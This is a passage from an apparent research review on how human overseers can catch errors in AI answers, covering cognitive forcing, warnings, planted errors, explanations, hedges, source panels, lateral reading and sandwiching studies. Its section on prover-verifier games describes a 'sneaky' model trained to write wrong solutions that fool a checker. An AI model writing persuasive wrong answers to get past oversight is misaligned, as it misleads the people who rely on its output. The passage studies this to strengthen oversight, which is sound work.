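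The keywords helped students choose the texts they had understood worst. They had not taught anyone more about the texts, since the groups did about equally well on the first test overall. Some of the later change in scores is probably chance, because very low scores tend to rise on a second test and very high ones tend to fall. But the delayed-keyword group also did best on questions that were new in the second test, with 66% right, against 51% and 55% in the other two groups.

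Later results are mixed. Delayed summaries worked about as well as keywords in two studies of college students, raising gamma from 0.28 to 0.60 and from 0.21 to 0.64. Engelen and colleagues found no benefit from either among 255 sixth-graders, whose average gamma was 0.10. Most of their test questions were about facts stated in the text, whereas half the questions on the 2003 study's first test required inference. In *Effects of keyword tasks and biasing titles on metacognitive monitoring and recall*, 213 undergraduates overestimated their learning less with delayed keywords than with immediate ones, but did not reread more effectively. In *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts*, Hausman and Kubik (2023) asked some of their 210 participants to recall a text silently before judging how well they understood it, but these participants' comprehension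 was no better a week later.

Using keywords to check AI answers is an extrapolation from reading research. An overseer could finish reading a long answer, do something else for a while, then write keywords for each section from its heading alone. If few come to mind for a section on drug interactions, for example, she can take that section to a pharmacist. A manager who read her keywords might learn much less about how well she understood the answer. In Engelen and colleagues' study, teachers saw their pupils' keywords and summaries but couldn't tell which texts each pupil had understood better.

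### Expecting questions about inferences

Readers also judge their understanding better when they know what kind of understanding they will need. Griffin and colleagues gave undergraduates science texts of 650 to 900 words. Memory questions tested facts stated in the text, such as how many of the world's volcanoes surround the Pacific. Inference questions tested what the reader could work out from it, such as where a volcano is least likely to occur. According to the text, most volcanoes are at the edges of continents, along island chains or under the sea, so the answer was the middle of a continent.

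Without instructions, students' predicted scores matched their results better on memory questions than on inference questions. The pattern reversed when the researchers told students that the test would require connecting different parts of the text. A brief description of the test was enough, while example questions alone had no effect. The description helped even when students received it after reading, so it must have changed how they judged their understanding, not only how they read.

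An employer could easily adapt this by telling overseers that they will have to say what would follow if a detail of the case changed. Someone checking advice on a heart drug might then ask herself how the dose should change for a patient with kidney disease. If she couldn't answer, she would know that remembering the recommended dose was not enough. Nobody appears to have tested this with AI answers.

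### Explaining each paragraph

In their fourth experiment, with 160 students, Griffin and colleagues combined this instruction with *self-explanation*. Some students had to ask themselves what each paragraph added, how it related to earlier ones and whether it raised new questions. Self-explanation alone improved relative accuracy by d = 0.75 over ordinary reading, and expecting inference questions alone improved it by d = 0.79. Students given both measures were more accurate than those given only one (d = 0.52). But neither measure reliably raised test scores.

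These results are more encouraging than those of Meyers and colleagues, whose participants came to doubt their understanding of everything after explaining one thing. This may be because Griffin and colleagues' students explained every text, so they could notice which explanations came easily. An overseer who wants to know which parts of an answer she hasn't understood should therefore explain all the important parts, not just one.

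Explaining might also expose a missing step or a contradiction, but these students weren't looking for errors. An overseer could instead invent a reason why a false statement makes sense, as some of Otero and Kintsch's readers did when they explained contradictions away. Putting that reason into her own words might make the statement more convincing to her.

### Forming an opinion before accepting the AI's

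*Cognitive forcing functions* are features of a task that interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the forcing versions, people answered before seeing its suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it. In the ordinary versions, they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

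| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Forcing also did not improve overall results. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that when it was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without forcing. Forcing apparently made people a little more reluctant to accept good suggestions as well as bad ones.

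People rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64) and liked them slightly less, though the difference in liking could have been due to chance. They also tended to do worse on the AI's mistakes when using the versions they liked and trusted more, so a company that chose its review software by overseers' preferences might choose a worse one. Waiting 30 seconds per answer also adds 50 minutes for an overseer who checks 100 answers.

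Forcing helped people more if they had a high *need for cognition*, meaning that they enjoy mental effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. People can also think a measure helps when it doesn't. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) had physicians diagnose a simulated case, some with an exercise meant to counter bias. Those who did the exercise thought it worked, but their diagnoses were no more accurate.

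Studies of language models show a similar trade-off. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to solve law school admission problems and estimate the number of beans in a jar. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. People whose advice left them to work out the recommended answer relied on their own judgement more successfully, but took significantly longer. Overall, the measures in the study made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept good advice. Because everyone answered alone first, the study can't show how much that step helped.

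*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that experiments on over-reliance have mostly used multiple-choice decisions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to checking a long answer in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained an error that carried over into the draft. Before giving their final verdict, some people had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan, some had to say what would happen if the plan's most important step changed or failed, some did both and some did neither.

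People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who answered the what-if question, but not reliably fewer than those who had no extra question. In the raw figures, the assumptions group judged the drafts most accurately, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, its odds of an accurate judgement were 0.45 times those of the group with no extra question. That would lower a 50% chance to about 31%. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, although those who answered it accepted the most faulty drafts.

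Answering first may be least useful to the overseers who most need help. Someone who knows nothing about trust taxation can only guess, and a guess would give her little reason to reject the AI's answer. Before reading that answer, she could instead list what a good one must cover, such as the country, the tax year and who receives the income. The list might help her notice an omission, but this extension of cognitive forcing is untested.

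### Warnings and instructions to look for errors

The simplest measure is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had 175 people decide whether tissue samples showed an invented disease by comparing the numbers of dark and light cells. The AI was consistently wrong about one type of sample. People who knew nothing about its accuracy misclassified 29% of those samples while using it. The error rate was 20% among people who had read that the AI was 80% correct, and 13% among those who had read that it was 20% wrong. The difference between the uninformed group and the "20% wrong" group was reliable only in the second half of the trials with AI.

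The warning did not make people do worse on the other samples, where the AI was right. So it did more than make them reject more suggestions, which seems to contradict the expectation that warnings change only response bias. This is probably because people could see the cells, and the warning made them look. The uninformed group had also noticed the AI's mistakes, estimating its error rate at 22%, but followed it anyway. In another experiment, a general warning about AI errors and bias also helped, but people given AI advice with a warning still made more errors than people without AI.

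The warning that helped Baker's students notice the error about Reagan worked because most of them knew the right state. An overseer reading an unfamiliar answer may lack such knowledge, and a warning may then only lead her to reject more answers, including right ones.

Tests with chatbots are less encouraging. Warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes failed in a randomised trial in medical education, reported in Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu's *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (2026). Bo and colleagues found that a disclaimer helped people decide when to rely on GPT-4o for the law school problems, but not for estimating beans. According to a research review described in TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026), warning labels are also a weak safeguard for chatbots that organisations provide.

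Longer training does not fully protect people from being misled by AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. They scored significantly lower when the researchers had inserted serious errors in its suggestions. Physicians without the course might have done even worse.

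### Rare errors and planted errors

People are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, varied how many of their questions contained a mistake, such as Moses in place of Noah. Participants missed many of the mistakes, but were more likely to catch one when mistakes were common. People who examine X-rays for weapons or tumours also miss a larger share of them when few images contain one.

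Inattention is one explanation, but even a fully attentive overseer has reason to accept more when errors are rare. In the standard signal detection model, the response bias that produces the most correct judgements is

$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}.$$

For an overseer whose sensitivity (d′) is 1, this gives:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Share of errors she catches |
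|---|---|
| 50% | 69% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 5% | Under 1% |

The overseer can tell right answers from wrong ones equally well in all three cases. But when only one answer in twenty is wrong, she will be right most often if she accepts nearly everything. Rejecting answers as readily as when half are wrong would make sense only if she considered missing an error 19 times as bad as rejecting a right answer. In medicine she might well think so, but someone who spends weeks approving good answers may gradually become more willing to accept answers anyway.

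An employer could counter this drift by planting known errors among the answers. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Planting errors would make them more common and give the overseer feedback on what she missed, which ordinary answers seldom provide. If the employer also included answers known to be right, it could measure her sensitivity as well as the number of errors she caught.

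The evidence for planting errors is indirect. Bottoms and colleagues asked about things people mostly knew, and a higher error rate can't give people knowledge they lack. Frequent errors also aren't always enough to make people catch them. Zheng and colleagues' participants missed most of the problems even though two-thirds of the answers were faulty.

Planted errors may also differ from real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten research papers. The test used equal numbers of errors from several categories, although some kinds may be far more common in real papers. The study acknowledges that nobody knows how well the results apply to natural errors. An overseer who practised on wrong dates and misplaced decimal points could become good at finding those and still miss an omitted side effect.

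Overseers may also learn the planted errors as facts. When participants in the experiment by Bottoms and colleagues missed a mistake, they became more likely to repeat it on a later general knowledge test. An employer should therefore reveal each planted error soon after the overseer's verdict. The employer should also make sure no faulty answer reaches a patient or customer.

### Pay and accountability

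Paying for accuracy is most likely to help when people could find the errors but don't bother to look. Speckmann and Unkelbach's payments reduced the Moses illusion only slightly, and incentives made no difference in Recchia and colleagues' experiment. Bo and colleagues offered bonuses for correct answers, and Ghosh and colleagues offered them for good feedback, but many participants still accepted mistakes. Neither of the last two studies included a comparison group without bonuses, so the bonuses may have prevented some errors.

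Overseers might also check more carefully if they have to defend their decisions to someone else. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study approved shared code line by line for a similar reason, but that is only one person's account. Accountability could also lead overseers to reject too many right answers if their employer blames them for approving wrong answers but never for rejecting right ones.

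Extra effort helps only if it goes into checks that could expose the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people who supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of tests for specific problems. A bonus might have led them to run more generic checks and feel even more confident.

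## Measures that change the answer

Developers can change the answer instead of how the overseer reads it. They can add reasons, sources or expressions of doubt, divide the answer into parts, or train the model to write differently. Such a change may make wrong answers easier to tell from right ones, which raises sensitivity (d′), or it may only make every answer more or less believable, which shifts response bias (c). The results below therefore cover right and wrong answers separately where researchers reported both.

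### Explanations that allow checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

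Someone who sees only the AI's suggestion must solve the maze or trust the AI. If the route is also highlighted, she can check the suggestion by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, the highlighted route reduced over-reliance and made people's final answers more accurate, but it made no reliable difference in the smaller mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In a small maze, following the route saves little effort because the maze is easy to solve.

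Further experiments supported this account. A route written out as directions ("left, up, right") worked no better than the suggestion alone. Colouring the route blue after it crossed a wall reduced over-reliance to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced over-reliance, probably because anyone who made the effort could find the wall.

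*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives an example of an explanation that doesn't let the reader check the AI's answer. An AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. But the reviewer later complains about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. The reader has to read the whole review to find that out, so the highlighting saves her no work. By contrast, highlighting would let her check an answer about where Einstein was born if it marked the sentence stating his birthplace in a source she trusted.

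Fok and Weld argue that most explanations resemble the film example. They list 29 tasks from earlier experiments and judge that the explanation let people check the AI's answer in only five. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened without explanations, when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. These results support the argument, although Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed checking. The maze study is one of their five, so the two papers largely agree.

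Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*. If a person can recognise all its right answers, and solves the remaining problems herself with probability *h*, their joint accuracy is

$$a + (1-a)h.$$

In Fok and Weld's example, a person who scores 80% alone reaches 82% with the help of an AI that is right only 10% of the time. A non-expert overseer may score close to zero alone, so her accuracy with the AI would barely exceed the AI's own. But she would know which answers had failed the check and could send those to an expert.

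The harder problem is that a non-expert may be unable to do the check. Anyone can recognise a wall in a maze, but an overseer reading tax advice may not know that one step relies on a repealed rule. The maze experiments needed no specialist knowledge, and the highlighted route always exposed the AI's mistake, so applying their results to specialist prose is an extrapolation.

The evidence an overseer needs also depends on the question. A route shows that an exit is reachable, but not that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld suggest that checking this would require seeing the shortest route to every exit. Similarly, an overseer who wants to know whether a recommended drug is the best choice would need to see the case for the alternatives.

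In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had 80 participants check factual claims with either a search engine or a language model's explanations. With the explanations, participants worked faster and were similarly accurate overall, but they relied on the explanations too much when the explanations were wrong. Giving arguments for and against each claim reduced this over-reliance, though participants still did not do significantly better than with a search engine.

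### Reasons, sources and visible contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how explanations and sources affected people's reliance on right and wrong AI answers separately. They gave 308 people yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The table gives d′ and c calculated from the group averages.

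| Added to the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations made people agree more with both kinds of answer, so they mainly changed response bias. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, so they improved sensitivity. People still accepted 68% of the wrong answers.

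Opening the sources may explain part of the improvement. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Part of that difference may be because more careful people were more likely to click. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. The researchers had found that the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Weaker sources might only make a wrong answer look better supported.

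Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that Brazil had more than two-thirds of South America's population, but gave figures of 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. Contradictions were a useful warning sign because no explanation for a right answer contained one. But people still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent.

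Kim, Vaughan and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. This could help an overseer who would otherwise miss a conflict between distant paragraphs. It would not expose an answer that was wrong but consistent.

### Expressions of doubt

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges, which are phrases that express uncertainty. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. One group worked without AI, and the others saw AI answers, half of which were wrong. For some people, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For others, half began with a general one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers added the hedges regardless of whether the answer was right.

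The figures below come from the researchers' exploratory estimates, with d′ and c calculated from them.

| Group | Answers | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | All | 89% | 67% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First-person hedges | Without a hedge | 92% | 56% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| | With a hedge | 89% | 48% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| General hedges | Without a hedge | 95% | 67% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
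| | With a hedge | 83% | 52% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

Within each group, a hedge made people less likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. It did not improve their sensitivity, which is what we would expect if the hedges carried no information about the answer.

However, people who saw first-person hedges on some answers were also better at judging the unhedged answers than people who saw no hedges. Seeing occasional hedges may have prompted them to check more. In that group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. These differences are rough because the study had only four right and four wrong answers. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without AI answered correctly 65% of the time, more than any group with AI.

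Hedges would help more if models used them mostly on wrong answers. Suppose the general hedges had appeared on 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, instead of half of each. If people had reacted to each hedge as they did in the experiment, they would have accepted 94% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones. Their d′ would have been about 1.3, compared with about 1.0 for random hedges. Steyvers and colleagues' reanalysis, in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, also found an improvement.

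Small changes in how an answer expresses confidence can greatly affect whether people rely on it. According to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 68% of answers with "I'm fairly sure it's" but only 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's". A model that often hedges correct answers could therefore lead readers to discard many of them.

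First-person hedges, the wording that helped most in the medical experiment, also made people less willing to use the AI. Average willingness was 2.91 out of 5 with these hedges and 3.25 without any hedges. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot therefore has a reason to avoid them.

A hedge at the start of a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful, but highlighting uncertain passages could. Kim, Liao and colleagues describe earlier tests of highlighting in computer code and search answers as promising, particularly when the highlights match the real uncertainty. Matching them is difficult because a model's probability for its next word is not the probability that its claim is true. A model might split its probability between "doctor" and "physician", which makes no difference to the reader, and give high probability to the words of a popular misconception. Highlights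 based on these probabilities could lead an overseer to check the harmless word but trust the misconception, which isn't highlighted.

### Shorter, layered and divided answers

Removing an explanation leaves less to read, but it also removes support for right answers. In the 2025 experiment, people who saw only an answer and its sources chose correctly on 73.4% of the questions that the AI got right and 31.8% of those it got wrong. With an explanation as well, they scored 79.9% and 23.1%. If the AI is right with probability *a*, the shorter version produces more correct answers overall only when

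$$8.7(1-a) > 6.5a,$$

which means that the AI must be right less than about 57% of the time. With a better AI, the shorter version still catches more errors, but people reject so many right answers that they score lower overall. An overseer might accept that cost if a missed error could harm a patient. These figures come from one-paragraph explanations of simple facts, so the threshold would differ for other answers.

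A layered answer begins with a summary and lets the reader open the details, which could spare specialists the definitions that novices need. Haddad and colleagues' logs don't show whether readers of such reports open the sections that contain errors. If the model left a serious side effect out of the summary, a reader might never open the section that mentioned it.

Software can also divide an answer into single claims and check each one. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) describe several such systems in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*. Claimify extracts claims from complex sentences and identifies those too ambiguous to resolve, while Facts&Evidence checks claims against web sources. Sarkar and colleagues warn that nobody has settled how small the claims should be or how much context each must keep. "This drug is safe for adults without kidney disease" becomes dangerous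 if the software shortens it to "This drug is safe for adults".

Even when each claim in an answer is sensible, small error rates add up. If an answer contains 20 independent claims and each has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If an overseer wrongly doubts 5% of true claims, she will doubt at least one claim in 64% of such answers that contain no errors. If she rejected every answer with a claim she doubted, she would discard most of the error-free ones. She would do better to look up the doubtful claim or ask someone about it.

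Checking claims separately also misses faults in the answer as a whole. Every claim may be true, but the conclusion may not follow from them, or the answer may leave out an important risk. Splitting an answer into claims should help most with factual mistakes that someone can look up. The idea that it helps non-experts judge whole answers is still largely an assumption.

### Showing how each claim is supported

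Most systems that compare an answer with its sources label each claim as supported or unsupported. Sarkar and colleagues think these two labels hide too much. They asked four commercial AI systems for a fictional company's revenue, which the source document gave as "total revenue". One system repeated the figure exactly, another rounded it, and a third called it just "revenue". The document supported all three answers, but a careful reader might question the third, because "revenue" might not mean the same thing as "total revenue".

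One proposal is to label the different kinds of support for a claim, such as direct quotation, paraphrase and deduction that depends on an assumption. If the source reads "The cat sat on the mat", the claim that an animal sat there depends on the assumption that a cat is an animal. An overseer could use the labels to find the steps that need the most thought. For example, a claim that a company is "doing well" depends on someone's choice of what counts as doing well, even if all the figures are correct.

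Sarkar and colleagues have proposed the labels but not yet tested them on readers. They plan to check first whether people and models can apply the labels consistently. Even an accurate label would show only how a claim relates to its source, so a claim quoted directly from an unreliable website could still be false.

*Provenance density*, proposed by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, has been tested with readers. A panel beside the text shows how much of it is supported, for example "5/5 claims verified". The score builds on the web searches described earlier and gives more weight to reputable and closely matching sources. The software also has the model answer the question five times and lowers the score if the answers contradict one another.

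The test used 81 people, who rated short academic texts from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

| Shown with the text | True texts | Fabricated texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.78 | 6.28 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" label | 6.70 | 5.04 | 1.66 |
| Provenance density panel | 8.08 | 3.93 | 4.15 |

The panel produced the largest difference, but the researchers had set it by hand to be correct every time. Participants could tell true from false by reading the panel and ignoring the text. The experiment therefore shows that people will follow such a signal, but it did not test whether software can supply a reliable one.

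On real AI answers, the software's full score did little better than the density of evidence alone. Its AUC was 0.535, which corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.12 in the standard signal detection model. If readers trusted the live panel as much as they trusted the perfect one, it would change which answers they believed but barely help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

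Developers can also train the model itself to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this quality *legibility* in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They worked with school mathematics problems, where training a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder to follow.

They adapted an earlier game by Anil and colleagues, in which a model called the prover writes solutions and another, the verifier, judges them. The verifier was a small model, weaker than the prover. Training repeated these steps:

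1. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept.
3. A "sneaky" prover learned to write incorrect solutions that would fool the verifier.
4. The verifier trained again, so that it could learn from the provers' latest attempts.

Over the rounds of training, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. The researchers then asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As training progressed, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's.

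These results don't show that people got better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The sneaky prover was trained to write wrong solutions, so lower accuracy on its solutions means people accepted more of them. Higher accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions could partly reflect the prover's improvement, since even someone who accepted everything would score higher as the prover made fewer mistakes. The method is most useful if developers release only the helpful prover and people can catch the mistakes it still makes.

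The sneaky prover also shows that training a model to convince a weak judge can make it better at misleading people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has a similar risk, but the prover-verifier game at least trains the verifier to resist deception. The game may be harder to apply outside school mathematics, because readers of other material often can't verify each step from the text alone.

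Later researchers have pursued related ideas, including debate and checking randomly chosen parts of an answer, both described in the first section. These methods remain mostly experimental.

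## Evidence, counter-arguments and checks from outside the answer

If an answer puts the mitral valve on the wrong side of the heart, an overseer who doesn't know the correct side needs information from outside the answer to catch the mistake, because rereading won't reveal it. She could search the web, ask a second AI to argue against the first, or run a program that checks the reasoning. Each of these helps only if she can work out what the new information implies about the answer.

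### Lateral reading

*Lateral reading* means leaving an unfamiliar web page soon after opening it to find out about it from other sources. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew (2019) watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge websites. In one task, participants compared two professional-looking pages about bullying, each from an American medical organisation. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for children's doctors, while the American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away from it after a dispute over adoption by same-sex couples.

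All ten fact-checkers and half of the historians judged the Academy's page more reliable, while most of the students preferred the College's. The historians and students tended to stay on a page and judge it by features such as its logo and references. The fact-checkers opened new tabs and searched for the organisation's name, so they read less of the page and reached better conclusions sooner. The historians in Wineburg's 1991 study also began by asking who wrote a document, but on the web that question helps little if the reader looks for the answer on the author's own site.

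People can learn lateral reading fairly quickly. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg and colleagues had teachers in one school district give six 50-minute lessons on it. The 271 students who took the lessons improved more at judging online sources than the 228 students in ordinary classes.

These studies concerned websites, so applying them to AI answers is an extrapolation. A chatbot's answer has no author whose reputation the overseer can look up, but she can look up the reputation of its sources. If an answer cites an unfamiliar institute, she could search for what others say about the institute before reading its report. She could also search for the claim itself.

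However, searching the web can backfire. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge recent news articles and encouraged some of them to search the web first. Those who searched were more likely to believe the false articles, mainly when the search engine returned low-quality sites. People who searched for an article's own headline were especially likely to get such results. An overseer who pastes a sentence from an AI answer into a search engine may likewise find pages that repeat the same mistake, so she would do better to phrase the question neutrally.

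### Questioning the model and researching its claims

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on people who lacked the knowledge to answer the questions themselves. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave their own answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had asked the model the same questions directly beforehand, and it had got exactly three of each person's four right.

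Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored reliably higher, at 75%, by accepting the model's direct answer every time.

Half of the participants also saw AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a reliable benefit overall. But they were more accurate than the others on the questions the model had got wrong, with no clear loss on the questions it had got right. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

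Participants ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had first got wrong. Together with the overall score, this implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the model's first answer was right, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. Even that figure slightly overstates their skill, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model had supported the correct answer this time. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that this method would fail with a model that was consistently wrong or that concealed its errors competently.

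The second experiment gave people web access and more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers gave an initial opinion, read a long answer by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-written research questions. The list for a Lojban translation, for example, included looking up the exact meaning of the two verbs that differed between the possible answers.

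The lists of suggested questions did not help. Freelancers who had them scored 73%, compared with 74% for those who didn't. The first 67 freelancers did slightly but reliably worse with the lists. The difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who got clearer instructions and a bonus for each correct answer. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better questions might have worked.

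Doing their own research also made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. A long wrong answer usually contains many true statements. Someone who checks three of them may feel surer of the conclusion, even though the mistake is elsewhere in the answer.

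Ten more people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They also scored 73% overall, but their individual scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 freelancers who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that AI answers hold good researchers back, but the result suggests a different way to combine AI answers with human research.

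Suppose someone researches each question before she sees the AI's answer and is right 73% of the time, while the AI is right 75% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 62% of the questions, and the chance that an answer they agreed on was right would be

$$\frac{0.73 \times 0.75}{0.73 \times 0.75 + 0.27 \times 0.25} \approx 0.89.$$

She could accept those answers and send the other 38% to an expert. In practice, hard questions would often mislead both of them, so the true figure would be lower. The comparison is informative only if she reaches her own view first.

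### An earlier and more hopeful result

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people working with a chatbot could beat both the chatbot and their own unaided performance. Their experiment used a *sandwiching* design, in which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. Participants answered exam questions on specialised subjects, or questions about a 5,000-word story they had five minutes to read. With the chatbot's help, they scored about 10 percentage points more than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points more than they did by themselves.

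The results came from only four people per task. For each task, the researchers excluded a fifth person who had done so well unaided that the model could add little.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations to find out where the gain came from. On the exam questions, participants who got the right answer had sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got the wrong one. In a second dataset the difference was larger, at 3.6 against 5.8. If cross-examination had exposed the chatbot's mistakes, longer conversations might have ended better. But harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the figures don't show that asking more did any harm. For the stories, the number of messages made no difference.

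The reanalysis suggests a simpler explanation for the exam results, which is that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the chatbot. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of four-choice questions and guesses the rest. Alone, she scores about 48%. If a chatbot that is right 65% of the time answers the questions she doesn't know, and it is no worse at those than at the others, together they score

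$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.65 \approx 76\%.$$

She beats the chatbot by 11 points without detecting any errors in its reasoning. The gain comes entirely from questions that she could answer and the chatbot couldn't. It shrinks as models learn more of what people know, and it is zero for a non-expert overseer who knows none of the answers.

### Passages, explanations and arguments for both sides

Si and colleagues compared several kinds of help. Participants judged claims that other people had written from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins, when he was fifth. Some participants saw ten passages from Wikipedia, some saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, and some saw both. Others saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim.

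ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, though not all participants saw them. The table separates the claims ChatGPT judged correctly from those it got wrong. d′ and c are calculated from the averages, counting agreement with ChatGPT's verdict as acceptance.

| Shown with the claim | People right when ChatGPT was right | People right when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
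| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

People who saw arguments for both sides were less likely to agree with ChatGPT than people who saw a single explanation, both when it was wrong and when it was right. The two groups were about equally good at telling its correct verdicts from its mistakes (sensitivity, or d′), so the second argument mainly made people less ready to agree. Passages may have improved sensitivity a little, but with 16 people per group, the differences in d′ are rough estimates.

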